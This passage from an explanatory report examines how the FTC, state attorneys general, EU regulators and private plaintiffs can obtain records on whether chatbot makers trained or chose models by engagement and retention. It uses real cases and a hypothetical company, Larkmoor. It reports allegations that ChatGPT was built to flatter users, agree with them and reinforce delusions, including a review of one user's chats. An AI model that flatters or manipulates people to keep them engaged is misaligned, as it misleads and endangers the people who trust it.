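In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from user engagement, process what users write, develop and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* connects the inquiry to a concern also raised in Arizona's later lawsuit against OpenAI, that people may trust a friendly chatbot too much.

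A company's answer to the FTC's question about money could show why it values retention, but even a full answer might describe only subscriptions and advertising. To trace the label route, the FTC would need to know how a return visit became a training label. Its questions about testing are closer to the model-selection route, but they concern harm, so a company could answer them without discussing which candidate had the best return rate. The public usually learns the results of a 6(b) study through a report on the industry, and the law limits which of companies' confidential commercial information the FTC can publish.

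The FTC went further in 2026 by investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The reported subjects don't include retention or A/B tests. Testimony could still help in a case about product metrics, because witnesses can explain reasons that nobody wrote down.

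Investigators in a deception case would have a direct reason to examine launch records, because they would have to compare what the company told the public with what it did. For example, OpenAI has said that it doesn't measure success by time spent. Launch dashboards that ranked candidate models by session length would undermine that statement, though dashboards that ranked them by daily return would not.

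### What have state attorneys general demanded?

State attorneys general enforce consumer protection law in the US and can investigate before they sue. In December 2025 a bipartisan group wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the recipients and describes the letter as demanding more quality control and other safeguards. Such a letter can't compel a company to produce records, but it may matter later because a company that received it can't easily claim it was never warned about sycophancy.

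The June 2026 subpoena can compel OpenAI to hand over records, and the subjects it reportedly covers are close to those of a lineage audit. HNGN's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General Over ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that New York's attorney general served the subpoena as part of an investigation involving dozens of states. The subpoena sought records on user engagement and retention, OpenAI's models and its internal policies. It also covered advertising, consumer and health data, and protections for minors and older users.

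Retention figures alone would show how many people came back, and model records might show which version they used. With both, investigators could start to check whether one had influenced the other. But a request for "retention" records might bring in thousands of pages about advertising and subscriptions and nothing about training, so investigators would have to ask which teams used each figure, and for what.

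Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company took the concerns seriously and intended "to engage constructively" with the states. Whatever OpenAI hands over will probably stay confidential unless the investigation leads to a lawsuit, a settlement or a public report.

### What do the lawsuits allege about engagement and training?

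Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, less than two weeks before that subpoena. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users in conversation by any means, regardless of truth. According to Florida, longer conversations benefit OpenAI by providing more training data, leading people to buy more expensive subscriptions and raising the company's market value. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's default setting lets OpenAI use conversations to improve the chatbot, and that Altman has personally chosen which features go into production.

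If those allegations are true, engagement gives OpenAI more material to train on, but that is different from using engagement to decide what the model learns. A company could collect millions of long conversations and then train only on the most accurate answers in them. In its allegations about prolonged conversations, Florida doesn't identify a retention metric, a reward weight or a rule for choosing between models, the facts that would establish one of the four routes.

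Florida alleges in its complaint that OpenAI designed sycophancy as a feature to draw users into deeper conversations. OpenAI says the sycophancy was the unintended combined effect of several changes. The company's records could distinguish between these explanations. A message asking engineers to increase flattery because it improved retention would support Florida, while separate tests in which each change looked harmless would support OpenAI. Staff may also have noticed flattery they had never asked for and released the model anyway because users liked it.

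Florida supports its case partly with examples of what ChatGPT wrote. It cites a review by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, of chats with Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a great mathematical discovery. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. These figures are evidence of how the chatbot behaved towards one person, but they don't show how it came to behave that way.

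Florida still has to prove these allegations. It says it makes those about the defendants' public statements from personal knowledge and all the others "upon information and belief," a phrase lawyers use for claims they have reason to believe but can't yet confirm themselves. A state can file a complaint without having OpenAI's internal dashboards, and it may obtain them through the case.

Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but coordinated, sharing lawyers and large passages of text. Each case is in its own state's courts, so one judge might order OpenAI to produce a record that another judge considers irrelevant.

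*'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the states' claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, then put users who trusted it at risk by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Open Magazine reports that Arizona also accuses OpenAI of designing it to encourage prolonged engagement, including among minors. That allegation gives Arizona a good reason to ask how OpenAI measures engagement and what it does with the results.

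*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa concentrates on missing warnings and restrictions. At the announcement, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused technology companies of racing "to have the most users". That race could involve the daily-user target that OpenAI set in October 2025, but Bird's remark isn't evidence that the target changed a model. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Nebraska relies on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act as well as two consumer protection statutes. The Act is another possible basis for requesting design records.

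OpenAI responded to the eight suits by saying that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections in the model itself, and said that policy should apply to the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In its reply to Florida, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, Action News Jax reported. OpenAI defended the product's safety in these replies but didn't say whether return rates influenced which models it trained or released.

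Other government cases vary in how likely they are to produce engagement records. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas accuses OpenAI of releasing a chatbot that is addictive to children, so the state has reason to ask about repeated use. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so California's lawyers are more likely to seek monitoring logs and records of research experiments than day-7 return rates.

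Kentucky has sued Character.AI, which runs a companion chatbot app. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes how little the public knows about how such chatbots are trained and tested. Character.AI tells users only that it built its models "with conversation in mind". Kentucky alleges that the company used models trained on vast, uncurated collections of internet text. This allegation concerns an earlier stage than training on user reactions.

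### How can a lawsuit turn allegations into evidence?

In a US lawsuit, each side can use a process called discovery to require the other to hand over documents, answer written questions and provide witnesses who testify under oath. In federal courts, the material must be relevant to a claim or defence and worth the cost of producing it, and state courts have broadly similar rules. A plaintiff who alleges that a company made its chatbot addictive on purpose can therefore obtain the company's A/B tests of how often users return much more easily than a plaintiff suing over an unpaid invoice.

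Private plaintiffs can also use discovery. Brooks has sued OpenAI and Altman, and Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) alleges that they curtailed safety testing and designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". To prove the design was deliberate, Brooks's lawyers would first need to establish exactly which version of the model he used. They would then have reason to ask who approved it and which test results the approvers saw.

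A request to Larkmoor for "all documents about optimising for engagement" might miss the analysis behind the weight on warmth, because nobody there described the analysis that way. A better request would ask for every input to the launch score, the scores of all eight candidates, and every document staff used to choose the reward weights. It would also define "engagement" to include return visits, follow-on messages and any composite score that depends on them.

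Discovery can also help when evidence is held outside the company or exists only in someone's memory. A plaintiff can subpoena a vendor for the instructions it gave annotators. Under the federal rules, the plaintiff can also list topics and require the company to send a witness prepared to answer on its behalf. That would be useful in a case like GPT-4o's, where no public account identifies everyone who approved the release. Confidential legal advice is generally protected, so the parties may dispute access to a launch discussion that included company lawyers.

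Government demands and lawsuits have already exposed engagement targets at social media companies. A group of states sued Meta in October 2023 with a heavily redacted complaint, and a fuller version became public the following month. The fuller version quoted Mark Zuckerberg's late-2015 goal of increasing time spent on Meta's products by 12% over three years. The states had obtained internal documents during their investigation, before they sued. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta had once had such goals but said it had since changed its approach.

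A target of this kind shows only what executives wanted. As with OpenAI's goal for daily users, an investigator would still have to link it to a specific change that engineers made, in this case a change to the weights that rank posts.

The public may never see most of what discovery produces. Judges often approve protective orders that let companies mark documents as confidential. These become public when a court unseals them or lawyers present them at trial, and many cases settle first. Bernard and Hendrix call Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states a landmark, and note that many of the new claims against OpenAI resemble the ones it resolved. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* puts the amount won from Meta at $942 million. A settlement can bring money and product changes without a trial, so it may also leave internal documents sealed.

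### What happens if the logs are gone?

The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI shows how difficult it can be to preserve evidence about a chatbot. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this would invade users' privacy. Its duty to save new logs ended that September, and the judge later ordered it to give the news organisations suing it a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

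In 2026, the Times and other news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They accused it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content in its training data and in ChatGPT's outputs. These are one side's allegations in a court motion and don't establish that OpenAI did either.

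Both problems could arise in a case about product metrics. If a company deletes its logs, nobody can rerun the job that turned conversations into labels. If it keeps the logs but an opponent doesn't know that a search tool exists, the opponent may accept a claim that searching them would be impractical.

Suppose Larkmoor deletes raw usage logs after 30 days, and a user sues on 15 December, three months after the release of Lark 5. The logs behind the launch test are gone. The saved dashboard, R9's training file and the 2 June message about warmth may still exist, and they would be enough to document several of the arrows. But if Larkmoor also deletes internal messages after six months, it deleted that message, the best evidence of why the weight changed, less than two weeks before the lawsuit.

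A company normally has to start preserving relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Ordinary deletion before then usually brings no penalty. An order or request that covers only "ChatGPT conversations" might not protect test assignments, ratings or old versions of a dashboard, so lawyers need to name those records early. Under the federal rules, a judge must find that the company meant to deprive its opponent of lost electronic records before telling a jury to presume they were unfavourable to the company.

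Privacy makes this harder, because keeping every conversation indefinitely would expose people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. The eight states are also seeking data deletion, according to Stanciuc. If a court orders OpenAI to delete children's conversations, it could first require the company to save the counts, test results and decision records that don't contain the conversations' text, so that the deletion doesn't destroy evidence of how the harm happened.

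### What can each authority reach?

| Authority | Records it can reach | Would the public see them? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Training methods, data selection and key design choices. It can request A/B results or launch records if it needs them to check compliance | Generally no, because the Act protects confidential information |
| EU public summary | Whether the company trained on user data, and general descriptions of its sources | Yes, but not the metrics, weights or release rules |
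| FTC study orders | Written answers about engagement, chatbot design and testing for harm | Usually only through a report on the industry |
| FTC subpoenas | Documents and testimony relevant to a suspected violation, possibly including launch records | Usually not, unless a public case follows |
| Attorneys general's December 2025 letter | None by compulsion | The letter is public, but companies can keep their replies private |
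| June 2026 multistate subpoena | Records on engagement, retention, models and internal policies | Usually not, unless a lawsuit, settlement or report discloses them |
| Courts in state lawsuits | Relevant training files, A/B results, launch records, messages and sworn testimony | Partly, through court filings, unsealed documents or a trial |
| Courts in private lawsuits | The same kinds of records, if they are relevant to the plaintiff's claims | Partly, and often not if the case settles early |
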